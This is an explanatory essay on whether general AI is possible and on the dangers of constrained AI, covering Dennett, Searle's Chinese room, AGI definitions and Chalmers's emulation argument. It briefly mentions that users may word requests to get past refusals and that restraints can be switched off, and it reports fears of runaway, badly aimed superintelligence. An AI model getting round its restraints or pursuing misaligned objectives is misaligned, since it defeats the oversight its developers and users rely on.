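# Strong AI and constrained AI: whether general machine intelligence is possible, and what dangers limited systems pose without it

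## Where the question comes from

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is an artificial system that can do, or learn to do, the broad range of cognitive tasks that people can. A narrow AI system can do one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess or sorting photographs. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the 1950s about whether anyone could build a general AI. A separate debate is about the harm that narrow systems can do, whether or not anyone ever builds a general one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2019) took a position on both in a short passage of *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, which is a good place to start because readers can check each of its claims separately.

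### Wiener's book and the 2019 collection

Dennett was replying to a book almost seventy years old, Norbert Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had coined the word "cybernetics" for the science of control and communication in animals and machines. He had published a technical book under that title in 1948. In the 1950 version, written for general readers, he left out the difficult mathematics and wrote more about society. In the first edition, he set out to explain what the new computing and control machines could do in fields that people had thought purely human, and to warn against exploiting that power selfishly.

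The computers of the time were weak. Wiener estimated that they could examine every line of chess two moves ahead in the time a player has for one move, and that looking a third move ahead would take enormously longer. He still expected learning machines before long, and they worried him. He wrote that a decision-making machine that cannot learn is completely literal-minded, so nobody should let it decide anything before examining the laws that govern its actions. A machine that can learn, he wrote, "will in no way be obliged" to decide as its owners would have. But he thought the machines of his own day were helpless by themselves, and he mainly feared the people who might use them to control others.

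John Brockman's *Possible Minds* (2019) collects twenty-five essays that start from Wiener's book. Brockman, a literary agent and the founder of the website Edge, chose contributors ranging from physicists and computer scientists to a geneticist and an art historian. In *Why Technologists Fail to Think of Moderation as a Virtue* (2019), Evan Selinger reports that Brockman asked the contributors how the changing stories about AI support or contradict Wiener's worries. According to Selinger, most of the book is about how narrow AI is shaping society now and how general AI might shape it later. Selinger, a philosopher, was not much impressed. He had found better analyses elsewhere and wished Brockman had given political economy some priority in choosing the contributors.

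The contributors disagreed. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and investor who helped develop Skype, thought that continued progress could set off a runaway process that would probably kill everyone. He called the usual debate about unemployment and biased algorithms "stunningly parochial", in a phrase that Selinger quotes. The computer scientist Stuart Russell feared that superintelligent machines, which would far exceed human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks, would have badly specified objectives that conflicted with human ones. The psychologist Steven Pinker saw no law that intelligent agents must become megalomaniacs. Dennett accepts that machines could one day be as autonomous as people, but he regards fantasies about their enslaving humanity as a distraction from learning to live with much simpler machines.

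### Dennett's three claims

The essay is titled "What Can We Do?" in the book, and *Wired* ran an adapted version on 19 February 2019, the day Penguin Press published the collection. Dennett argues that people adopt a cheap, handy technology and after a while cannot manage without it, much as primates on a diet of fruit lost the ability to make their own vitamin C. He sees AI as the next such technology, if it has not become one already. Taking up Wiener's word "helpless", he argues that AI systems extract patterns from what people have produced but lack the goals, strategies and capacity for self-criticism that would let them reflect on their own thinking. He considers them tools rather than colleagues, and thinks the great danger lies in missing the difference.

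The central passage follows. Strong AI, which for Dennett is simply another name for general AI, is "possible in principle but not desirable". The "far more constrained AI" within practical reach is not necessarily evil, he continues, yet it has its own dangers, "chiefly that it might be mistaken for strong AI". By constrained AI he means useful systems that fall well short of strong AI and have no goals, self-criticism or responsibility of their own. The passage runs three claims together:

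1. Strong AI is possible in principle.
2. Strong AI is not desirable.
3. Constrained AI has dangers of its own, and the chief one is that people will mistake it for strong AI.

Dennett gives almost no argument that strong AI is possible. He remarks only that artificial agents could in principle be as autonomous and as self-enhancing as any person. "In principle" here means that neither logic nor physics rules strong AI out, which is a much weaker claim than that people could build it with the knowledge, time and resources they can actually have. In 2019 he thought the gap between existing systems and those in science fiction was still huge, and that many experts as well as laymen underestimated it.

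Dennett argues that strong AI is undesirable because its promises would have little credibility. In a seminar at Tufts University, he asked his students to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own behalf, rather than as a stand-in for a human owner. The difficulty is making the robot's promise credible, not getting it to understand the clauses. A promise is credible when the promiser would lose something by breaking it, and a robot of the usual kind has very little to lose. Locking it up would barely inconvenience it, and dismantling it would not kill it as long as a copy of its software survived. Dennett imagines people who could make weekly backups of themselves. One of them might dive off a high bridge on Saturday for the thrill and carry on from Friday night's copy. An artificial agent would always be in that position. He adds that the world already has more than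 enough conscious agents for the tasks that need them.

Dennett's argument is about conscious agents with the standing of persons, whereas general AI is a matter of ability. A system could match people across the whole range of cognitive tasks and still only give advice, while a human signs the contracts. Dennett also allows that some "special provision" might make artificial agents vulnerable, though he doubts that designers could make it foolproof against a cunning machine. If the argument works, it gives people good reason not to rely on the word of an agent that nobody can punish, but it doesn't show that general ability is undesirable.

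Dennett claims that constrained AI is dangerous, and he also ranks the dangers. Evidence could easily support the first claim but contradict the ranking. One danger he describes, the cheap forgery of audio and video recordings, can destroy the value of recorded evidence without anyone mistaking the forging program for strong AI. His position will also apply less as systems become more general, because treating them as strong AI will be less of a mistake.

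In *Norbert Wiener's Human Use of Human Beings is more relevant than ever*, another contributor, the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd, gave a reason to doubt that faster computers alone would produce strong AI: "Raw information-processing power does not mean sophisticated information-processing power."

### The machines of 2019

Dennett's main example of the AI of his day was Watson, an IBM system that had beaten human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. He called the victory a genuine triumph, but noted that Watson had taken person-centuries of design work. The quiz's formulaic rules suited a machine, and the organisers still had to revise them before Watson could compete. It also used thousands of times more energy than a human brain. The geneticist George Church, another contributor, put the figures at 85,000 watts for Watson and 20 for the brain. IBM's advertisements suggested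 that Watson had a general ability to converse, which it did not. Dennett thought that turning Watson into a many-sided agent would be like turning a hand calculator into Watson. At best, he thought, it could be one component of such an agent, more like a cerebellum than a mind.

Other programs of the period had equally uneven abilities. Computers had beaten the world champions of chess and Go, and newer ones could recognise patterns, such as a circle that looks like an ellipse because it is seen at a slant. But no robot could tidy a room, and Lloyd pointed out that robots capable of precision welding could not tie their own shoes. Edge's *How will AI change our lives?* (2019) also includes strategy games, news articles and protein folding among the accomplishments of the time. Different programs did these things. Pinker called each system an "idiot savant" with little ability to handle problems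 outside its design, a line quoted by Kirkus Reviews.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman objected to such remarks in a comment for Edge's *The Possible Minds Conference*, a follow-up to the book. He wrote that AI was moving so fast that present-tense statements about it "are dated almost before they are uttered". He recalled that his teacher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel said in the 1950s that computers would never understand language, then immediately explained that by "never" he meant at least fifty years. Dennett had partly allowed for this problem by writing that AI systems did not "(yet)" have the capacities he listed, and by offering Watson as a landmark only "for the time being".

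The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that by the end of 2025, general-purpose systems could converse fluently in many languages, write and debug code, and solve graduate-level problems in mathematics and science. The leading systems of late 2026 often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

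### Basic terms

A *model* is the mathematical core of an AI system. It takes in numbers that represent a text or a picture, performs a long series of calculations on them, and produces numbers that represent more text, an image or an action. The *system* is the whole product around the model. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. The distinction matters in disputes about what AI can do, because a model with a browser and a memory can do things that the model alone cannot.

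Most leading models are *neural networks*, which consist of layers of simple units loosely inspired by the brain's neurons. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a *weight* (the strength of that particular connection), adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the sum. In a network that classifies pictures, the early layers may come to respond to edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers to combinations of these, such as faces, without programmers writing those features in.

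*Training* sets the network's weights. The network produces an output for an example, and an algorithm measures how far the output was from the target and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. For a leading model, according to Bengio and colleagues, developers repeat this with billions or trillions of examples, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, for weeks or months. Developers choose the data and the procedure but not the individual weights, which is a large part of why even they poorly understand the finished model's inner workings.

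A *large language model* is a neural network that developers first train on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. After the words "the capital of France is", it assigns a probability to each continuation, and training raises the probability of the one in the text. To write, it picks a continuation, adds it to the text and predicts again. Developers don't have to build a separate model for each task, so the same model can translate, summarise and write computer code. In a second stage, post-training, developers reward outputs that human judges prefer or that pass a program's check, such as a correct answer to a mathematical problem. Many recent models also produce intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. This takes more computing and helps most with mathematics, coding and science.

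Researchers compare systems using *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a university-level exam or a collection of programming problems. A high score is evidence of ability, but weaker evidence than it seems. Test questions sometimes appear in the training data, and Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which systems often perform better in tests than in the messier conditions of real work.

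A *tool* advises or computes while a person decides and acts, whereas an *agent* pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions itself. The same model can serve as either. Someone who asks a chatbot for an itinerary and then books the trains is using a tool. If a developer gives that model a browser, a memory and a means of payment, and the user tells it to arrange the trip, it works as an agent, making a plan, taking a step, checking the result and selecting the next step. Engineers also use the word "tools" for the browser and the memory that the agent uses. Dennett set a stricter standard for agents. They must have the capacity to be "moved by reasons", a phrase he takes from Kant, and a program could book trains without that capacity.

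## What "strong", "general", "narrow" and "constrained" mean

A program that books trains by itself has some independence, even if it is not "moved by reasons" in Dennett's sense. Working without supervision is therefore different from having a mind, though the usual words for kinds of AI tend to blur them. These are two of four properties worth distinguishing. Breadth is the range of tasks a system can do or learn to do. Level is how well it does them, usually compared with people. Autonomy is how much it decides and does without a person choosing or approving each step. Having a mind means understanding what words mean, holding beliefs and perhaps having experiences.

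"Narrow" refers only to breadth, and a narrow system can be better at its one task than any person. "Superintelligence" combines great breadth with a very high level of ability. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which covers breadth, level and autonomy but not whether the system has a mind. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) reject this definition and six others in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scheme separates breadth from level, as Aguilera Briones (2026) notes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. The scheme placed the leading language models of its time in its lowest category, "Emerging AGI".

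Dennett uses "strong AI" to mean general AI, but his argument about promises and punishment also assumes autonomy and probably a mind.

### Searle's strong AI and the Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle introduced the term "strong AI" in a different sense. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) used it for the view that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind" and literally understands things. He contrasted it with weak AI, the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, to which he had no objection. Müller's *Philosophy of AI* places strong AI in the tradition of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, whose organisers conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

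Searle's immediate target was the work of Roger Schank's group at Yale, which had written programs to answer questions about short stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Whether he ate the hamburger is not in the story, but such a program could answer that he didn't, because its programmers had given it general information about restaurants. Some AI researchers held that the program therefore understood the story. Searle responded by imagining himself doing the program's work.

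Searle imagines himself locked in a room, knowing no Chinese. People outside pass him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with English rules for matching its symbols to those in the first purely by shape. A third batch comes with more English rules for choosing which Chinese symbols to hand back. The English rules are the program. He doesn't know that the batches are background information about restaurants, a story, and questions about the story, or that the symbols he hands back are answers. Eventually he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

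Searle thinks it obvious that he still understands no Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it understands no Chinese either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reduces the reasoning to two premises and a conclusion:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system running it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
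2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

This rests on the idea that rules for handling symbols do not give the symbols a meaning. In Müller's example, a computer's switches are in a state that engineers write as 1010110, which by convention can stand for the letter V, the number 86 or a shade of grey. The switches work the same way whichever it stands for. Searle concludes that any meaning in a computer's symbols comes from the people who program and use it.

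The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system may understand Chinese even though he does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Dennett among the reply's defenders, which is a good reason not to assume that he means the same thing by "strong AI" as Searle does.

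Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not know the Chinese for "hamburger". Some defenders of the reply say that a subsystem inside him would understand Chinese. Searle objects that this subsystem would know only that one squiggle follows another. The only reason to credit it with understanding is that it gives the right answers, and the dispute is about whether right answers are enough. He adds that by that standard his stomach might understand things too, since one can also describe digestion as information processing.

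That answer assumes that Searle would know about any understanding that went on inside him. The philosopher David Cole points out that the people outside could ask, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not be Searle's or reflect his memories or opinions. If a mind is behind them, it isn't his, so his ignorance of Chinese is poor evidence about it. This is the virtual mind reply, which holds that a running program may create a mind distinct from both the man and the machinery, much as one games console can run a clever character and a stupid one. The reply seriously weakens the inference from "Searle doesn't understand" to "nothing here understands". But it doesn't establish that anything in the room understands, and philosophers still disagree about that.

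Whether general AI is possible hardly depends on who is right. Searle stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so his argument can't show that a program must fail at any task. His conclusion would imply a limit on ability only if certain tasks were impossible without understanding, and his own story rules this out for conversation. A program with no mind might draft contracts, design drugs or break into computers, and its lack of understanding wouldn't reduce the harm to its victims.

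Searle accepted that machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines that do. He allowed that an artificial device could think too if it had the same causal powers as a brain. He considered it an empirical question whether other materials have those powers, like whether photosynthesis could work with something other than chlorophyll. He denied only that running the right program is enough by itself for thinking. If he is right, that bears on whether a machine can mean its promises or deserve blame for breaking them, and therefore on Dennett's worries about artificial agents.

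### Defining generality

General AI in the sense of ability needs breadth and some minimum level, and both are hard to pin down. The most ambitious attempt dates from 2007, when the computer scientists Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter published a mathematical definition. In words, which Müller quotes, intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". As a formula it is:

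Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from what has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a maze, a game or a market. It receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate, with the rewards in each scaled so that they add up to at most 1.
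- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in the environment.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- Σ means "add up", and Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits long has a weight of about one in a million. An agent that can only play chess scores close to nothing, because chess is a single environment and its rules take many bits to write down. To score well, an agent has to do well in many simple environments, which it can do only by quickly working out what kind of environment it is in.

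The definition combines breadth and level in one number and does not refer to minds. But nobody can calculate the number, since no program can find K(μ) for every environment. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure program length. The formula has no term for time or energy, so an agent that found the best move by searching for a billion years would score as well as one that found it immediately. Goldfeder and colleagues quote a passage in which Legg and Hutter conceded that there were practical challenges to turning the definition into a usable test.

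*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) instead defines AGI by comparison with people, as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its thirty-three authors include Jaan Tallinn, whose fears about runaway AI appear in Brockman's collection, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist known for his scepticism about language models. The paper bases its list of abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over a century by studying which mental test scores tend to rise and fall together. Many modern intelligence tests follow the same theory.

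The list has ten areas, each worth 10%. Three cover what people mostly learn at school: general knowledge, mathematics and literacy. Three more cover memory: holding information in mind for a moment, storing it for the long term, and recalling it quickly and accurately. The rest are reasoning about unfamiliar problems, vision, hearing, and speed at simple tasks. Each area is divided into smaller abilities with sample tasks. For example, the examiner tests common sense by asking whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread, and memory storage by asking the system what it discussed with somebody the day before.

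On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 earned all 10 points in mathematics, all 10 in reading and writing, 9 in general knowledge, and 7 in reasoning, where GPT-4 had earned none. Both models got 0 for long-term memory storage because they could not carry what they learned in one conversation into the next. Hendrycks and colleagues call such a profile "jagged". They warn that engineers can hide the gaps, for instance by giving a model many documents every time because it cannot remember them. Both models are older than the leading systems of late 2026, so the scores show progress only up to 2025.

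The weights are a choice, as Hendrycks and colleagues admit, and so is adding up the scores. They note that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a plain average lets a high score in one area make up for a very low score in another. Stricter averages reduce this effect. For scores of 90 and 10, the ordinary average is 50, the geometric mean (the square root of 90 times 10) is 30, and the harmonic mean, which gives low scores even more influence, is 18. Fourati averages over a continuous range of such means, from the ordinary to the harmonic, and gets 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

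Fourati is right that a system with a severe gap is less general than its average suggests, but the figure of 24% is no more exact than 57%. Any zero would make the geometric and harmonic means zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and the final score depends partly on that number. The ten separate scores are more informative than either average.

The AI researcher François Chollet instead equates intelligence with how efficiently a system learns new skills, allowing for what it already knew, so a system that performs thousands of tasks might still rate poorly. Aguilera Briones compares Chollet's approach with the Levels of AGI and the ten-area test and concludes that the three measure different quantities. More evidence about what systems can do will therefore not settle every dispute about whether they are general, because people would also have to agree on what to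 measure.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, goes further and argues that calling a system general has no definite meaning until the speaker has specified four things: the family of tasks, how often each kind of task comes up, how to score performance, and what resources the system may use. The condition for breadth then takes this form:

P(score ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

P is the probability for a task drawn at random from the chosen mix, θ is the pass mark, and δ is the share of failures allowed. With a pass mark of 0.8 and a tolerance of 5%, a system is broad enough if it scores at least 0.8 on at least 95% of tasks drawn from the mix. An office assistant might pass easily on a mix of letters, spreadsheets and legal summaries but fail if half the tasks were diagrams.

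Majumdar proves that whether a system counts as general can depend on the mix of tasks. A system that does well on one task and badly on another passes if the mix consists entirely of the first and fails if it consists entirely of the second. Majumdar also states that arbitrarily small changes in the mix can overturn a verdict of generality, but the proof does not support this in general. It requires giving a failed task more weight than the tolerance δ, so a system that passes by a comfortable margin would still pass after small changes.

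Majumdar thinks "human-level" does not help, because people differ enormously and no one has specified which people, with what tools and how much time, are the standard. This is a fair complaint about loose usage, but many useful words are relative. People use "tall" successfully because the comparison group is usually clear. A claim about general AI can be checked once someone specifies the range of tasks and the human comparison. Hendrycks and colleagues tried to specify both, although they left the tools and time mostly open.

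### LeCun, Hassabis and the no-free-lunch theorem

In December 2025 two leading AI researchers argued in public over whether general intelligence exists. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who was leaving Meta, called the concept "complete BS" on a podcast, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that people use "general" to mean human-level, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. He gave the example of chess, which he said people are bad at because they lack the memory to search through enough possible moves.

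Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. A universal intelligence would do well in every possible environment. A general one, as Hassabis uses the word, has an architecture that could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He said the human brain and foundation models, the large models that developers train once for many uses, both have such an architecture. He called them approximate Turing machines, after Alan Turing's imaginary computer, which has unlimited memory and can run any program. As for chess, he found it amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game.

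Much of the disagreement between LeCun and Hassabis is about what "general" means. LeCun denies that people can do everything, but Hassabis doesn't claim that they can. Hassabis's criterion is too easy to meet, because an old desktop computer could run any program with enough added memory, and nobody would call it intelligent. Finding the right program for a new problem is much harder than running a program one is given. LeCun's criterion is too hard to meet if "general" has to cover every conceivable task. General AI usually means AI that can do the broad range of cognitive tasks that people can do or learn, which is a standard between these two. Whether evolution specialised people for those tasks doesn't affect whether a machine could do them too.

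Both camps mention the no-free-lunch theorem. The name covers several related results, and David Wolpert and William Macready published the best known of them in 1997. For example, suppose a learner must label four objects "yes" or "no". It sees the correct labels of three and has to guess the last one. There are sixteen ways to label four objects, and whichever three labels the learner sees, exactly two of the sixteen labellings fit them, one with "yes" for the last object and one with "no". A learner that guesses whichever label it has seen more often will be right for eight of the sixteen labellings. So will a learner that always guesses the opposite, and one that ignores the evidence and always says "yes".

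The same holds for larger problems. All learning methods do equally well on cases they have not seen when results are averaged over every possible pattern, with each pattern given the same weight. A learner can therefore beat chance only if it favours some patterns over others and the world happens to contain more of the patterns it favours. Majumdar concludes that no kind of learning is general across all distributions of tasks, and Hassabis likewise accepts that any finite system must specialise to some extent in what it learns.

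But the theorem does not show that general intelligence is impossible. It gives equal weight to every conceivable pattern, and almost all of them are noise. There are about a million trillion trillion ways to label a hundred objects, and for nearly all of them no rule is appreciably shorter than the list of labels. The tasks people care about come from a world with stable physical laws, grammars and habits, and a learner that exploits these regularities can outperform another on nearly all of those tasks. Legg and Hutter's measure gives simple environments much more weight than complicated ones, so the equal-weight average does not apply to it. If the theorem did rule out general intelligence, it would also imply that a person is no more intelligent than a beetle, because the two would learn equally well when averaged over all possible patterns.

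LeCun returned to the subject in February 2026 as a co-author of a paper by Goldfeder and colleagues that proposes dropping the concept of AGI. Replying directly to Hassabis, they argue that even if brains are roughly equivalent to Turing machines, which they doubt, people have finite memory, time and attention and can handle only a small fraction of possible problems. They add that Magnus Carlsen, often considered the best chess player in history, is good only by human standards, since writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly difficult.

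The paper uses the no-free-lunch theorem to argue against definitions that cover everything computable. It also argues that a system dividing a fixed supply of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This would be decisive if the tasks had nothing in common, but learning to read helps with law, medicine and history together. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves acknowledge that training on several tasks can improve performance when the tasks share a structure. When tasks conflict, training on all of them can make a system worse, which researchers call negative transfer. How much specialisation helps therefore has to be determined by experiment rather than from the theorem.

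In place of AGI, Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which they define as a system that can adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks beyond human ability. They would measure it by how fast it acquires new skills, which has the advantage that nobody has to list and test an endless number of tasks. Their slogan is that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry. Yet the new concept demands at least as much breadth as AGI, and a higher level of ability. They also don't say what makes a task useful, so it is unclear how much the definition covers. They accept that a system with specialised parts might match the specialists if it could send each problem to the right part. Most people would call such a system general.

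### Five cases

The four properties come apart in real examples:

| | Breadth | Level | Autonomy | Mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | One game | Far above any person | Chooses moves, nothing else | No |
| Protein-structure predictor | One scientific problem | Very high | None: scientists use its output | No |
| Watson | Quiz questions on any subject | Beat the human champions | Answered unaided during the quiz | Searle denied it |
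| Language model | Many kinds of task | Very uneven | Depends on the surrounding system | Disputed |
| Person | Wide, mostly through learning | Uneven | High | Yes |

A system's level has little to do with its breadth, as chess engines and AlphaFold show. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and Goldfeder and colleagues cite it as a triumph of concentrating design and training on one problem. Its level is hard to express in human terms because biologists traditionally found these shapes by experiment rather than by predicting them from a protein's sequence.

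Watson is harder to classify because its questions could be about any subject, but it had essentially one task, finding the answer that best fitted a clue. David Ferrucci, who led the IBM team, told Discover magazine that his goal "was to simply solve a task". A health insurer later used Watson to scan medical records and guidelines for doctors, which is some evidence of wider use, though searching and ranking documents is close to what it did on television. In a *Wall Street Journal* article that Warthen quotes in *Just FYI*, under a headline to the effect that Watson didn't know it had won, Searle applied the Chinese room argument to Watson. He thought that winning proved nothing about its mind.

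Language models have little autonomy when used as tools and a good deal when used as agents. They are clearly broader than Watson, but whether the best current models are broad and reliable enough to count as general is an empirical question.

Most definitions use people as the standard, but people fit some of them badly. On the ten-area scale, 100% means mastering every area, so many university graduates would fall short. A blind person would lose most of the marks for visual processing but could learn law or mathematics as well as anyone else. Human generality seems to lie in being able to learn a great variety of things, which does not require having every ability on a list.

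### Two senses of "constrained"

When Dennett described practical AI as "far more constrained", he meant that it was limited in ability. Watson could not hold an ordinary conversation, whatever its owners allowed it to do. But people also call a system constrained when somebody has kept it from doing something it could otherwise do. Developers can train even a very general model to refuse requests for help with weapons, cut off its access to the internet, or make it ask for permission before it spends money.

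Majumdar's framework allows for this distinction, because it scores a system's performance and records separately whether the system broke a rule. But its definition of AGI combines the two, along with autonomy, so a system must succeed at most tasks while rarely violating its constraints. A system that could do everything a person can but ignored its safety rules would therefore not count as AGI, although it is the kind that worries people most. It is simpler to treat ability and restraint separately.

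Removing a limit on ability requires discovering a better method, training a larger model or adding a missing part, whereas an owner may be able to remove a restraint just by changing a setting, and a user may find wording that gets past a refusal. Proposals to keep AI systems as tools depend largely on restraints, since the model inside the tool could often serve as an agent.

It can be hard to tell from the outside whether a system lacks an ability or is being held back. A chatbot that doesn't produce a working attack on a computer network may be unable to write one or may be refusing to. Dennett mainly feared that people would overestimate limited systems, but people can also underestimate a system that is held back, by mistaking a refusal or a missing connection for an inability.

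Some cases fall in between. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, which was a limit of the model tested. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that engineers might fix this by adding a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights from experience. If a company built that module and then switched it off for safety, users would see the same forgetful system as before, but the cause would now be the company's restriction.

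## Whether general AI is possible, in principle and in practice

A memory module might remove one of GPT-5's limits, but Dennett's essay gives little argument about whether engineers could remove all of them and build a system as general as a person. He said more in a public debate with the philosopher David Chalmers in Brooklyn on 9 March 2019, which Brockman published as *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (2019). Dennett argued that conscious AI must be possible because people are conscious and people are "robots made of robots made of robots". The smaller robots are cells and the molecular machinery inside them, none of which understands anything. He said there are "absolutely no secret ingredients", so one could in principle make a person out of other materials.

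Dennett was talking about consciousness, but a similar argument works for general AI, which requires only ability:

1. Human brains are physical systems, and they are generally intelligent.
2. Whatever in their working makes them intelligent could also occur in an artificial medium.
3. Nothing prevents people from building an artificial system that works in this way.
4. Therefore people could build general AI.

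If the first two premises are true, general AI is possible in principle. The third premise may mean that people could build it in principle, which Dennett would accept, or that they could build it in practice, which most of the recent critics deny.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defends the first premise against the obvious objection that there is more to thinking than the brain. He replies that every organ of the body appears to be a machine, meaning a system of law-governed parts that interact in law-governed ways, and that the brain is no exception. An opponent would need a strong form of dualism, in which a nonphysical mind changes what the brain does and no device could imitate the change. Holding that consciousness is nonphysical isn't enough, because a system might lack consciousness and still do everything a person does. Chalmers is sympathetic to some kinds of dualism about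 consciousness but sees little evidence for the strong kind, though he doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled.

The second premise is easy to accept for simple tasks. A brain, a computer, a network of water pipes or a crowd of people can each sort a list. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) give this example in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, though they think that trying to build general AI is hopeless. Searle denied that understanding carries over to a new medium as easily as sorting does. Chalmers sets that dispute aside by measuring intelligence only by a system's outputs. He argues that a machine whose outputs appeared superintelligent would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

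### Copying a brain

Chalmers's "emulation argument" has three premises: the brain is a machine, people will be able to emulate it before long, and an emulated brain would be at least as intelligent as an average person. He concludes that there will be human-level AI before long, unless something stops people from using their abilities. By emulation he means simulating the brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour, and by "before long" he means within centuries. The things that might intervene, which he calls defeaters, are disasters, active prevention and disinclination. In 2010, he thought human-level AI more likely than not by 2100, but would have been surprised to see it within thirty years.

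The most general reason to think that machines can simulate brains comes from physics. In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proposed that a Turing machine can compute anything that an idealised person could compute by following a mechanical procedure. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch extended this idea from procedures to physical systems, proposing that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every "finitely realizable" physical system, meaning roughly anything one could experiment on. He showed that an ordinary Turing machine can't do this for quantum systems in the strict sense he intended, and described a universal quantum computer that can.

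A simulation of a brain would use the standard quantum-mechanical rule for a closed system:

U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ)

Here H, the Hamiltonian, describes the system's energy, including the interactions among its parts, i is the square root of −1, and ħ is a constant of nature. U(t) turns the system's present state into its state after time t. A quantum computer given a brain's H and present state could therefore compute what the brain would do next.

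Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, present this argument and reject it. They correctly point out that Deutsch's principle is an unproven conjecture about physics. But the case for general AI requires only the weaker claim that some artificial device can approximate the processes that intelligence depends on.

Landgrebe and Smith also object that nobody could find H for a human brain, or measure the starting state of its roughly 10^26 particles, which constantly exchange energy and information with their surroundings. A particle-by-particle copy is out of reach, but intelligence can't depend on the exact state of every particle, because people stay intelligent while their brains replace molecules, change temperature and absorb caffeine. Landgrebe and Smith cite intoxication as evidence that thinking requires the whole system to work properly, but a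 drunk person's mistakes show only that some disturbances impair thinking.

Nobody knows how much of the brain's detail matters. According to Brockman's transcript, Dennett said that the brain has about 86 billion neurons and that glial cells may also play an important part in thinking. If so, he said, researchers have been studying the phone system and leaving out the people who use it. A simulation of the neurons alone might fail, and it might take decades to find out why.

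Landgrebe and Smith's last objection is that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one course of events, and would not predict what happens in an open environment. People can't predict that either, and they count as intelligent. *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (Simon, 2024) distinguishes between emulating one particular brain and emulating a brain of that general type. Small errors in the starting state may well make it impossible to match a particular brain thought for thought, but an emulation with such errors would still be thinking, just as identical twins both think even though their thoughts differ.

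### The example of evolution

Chalmers also argues that people could create general AI without copying a brain. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. They might use machine learning or artificial evolution, in which programs vary and compete. Chalmers notes that an opponent could say evolution needed supernatural help, an enormously complex history that nobody could repeat, or a great deal of luck.

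Luck is the most serious of these possibilities. Observers exist only where intelligence has evolved, so they would find themselves on such a planet even if evolution produced intelligence on only one planet in a billion billion. Evolution's success on Earth is therefore poor evidence that the search is easy. It is still conclusive evidence that matter can be arranged to be intelligent, just as birds were evidence that something heavier than air can fly. The evolutionary argument therefore supports the claim that general AI is possible in principle much better than it supports Chalmers's claim that it will come "before long".

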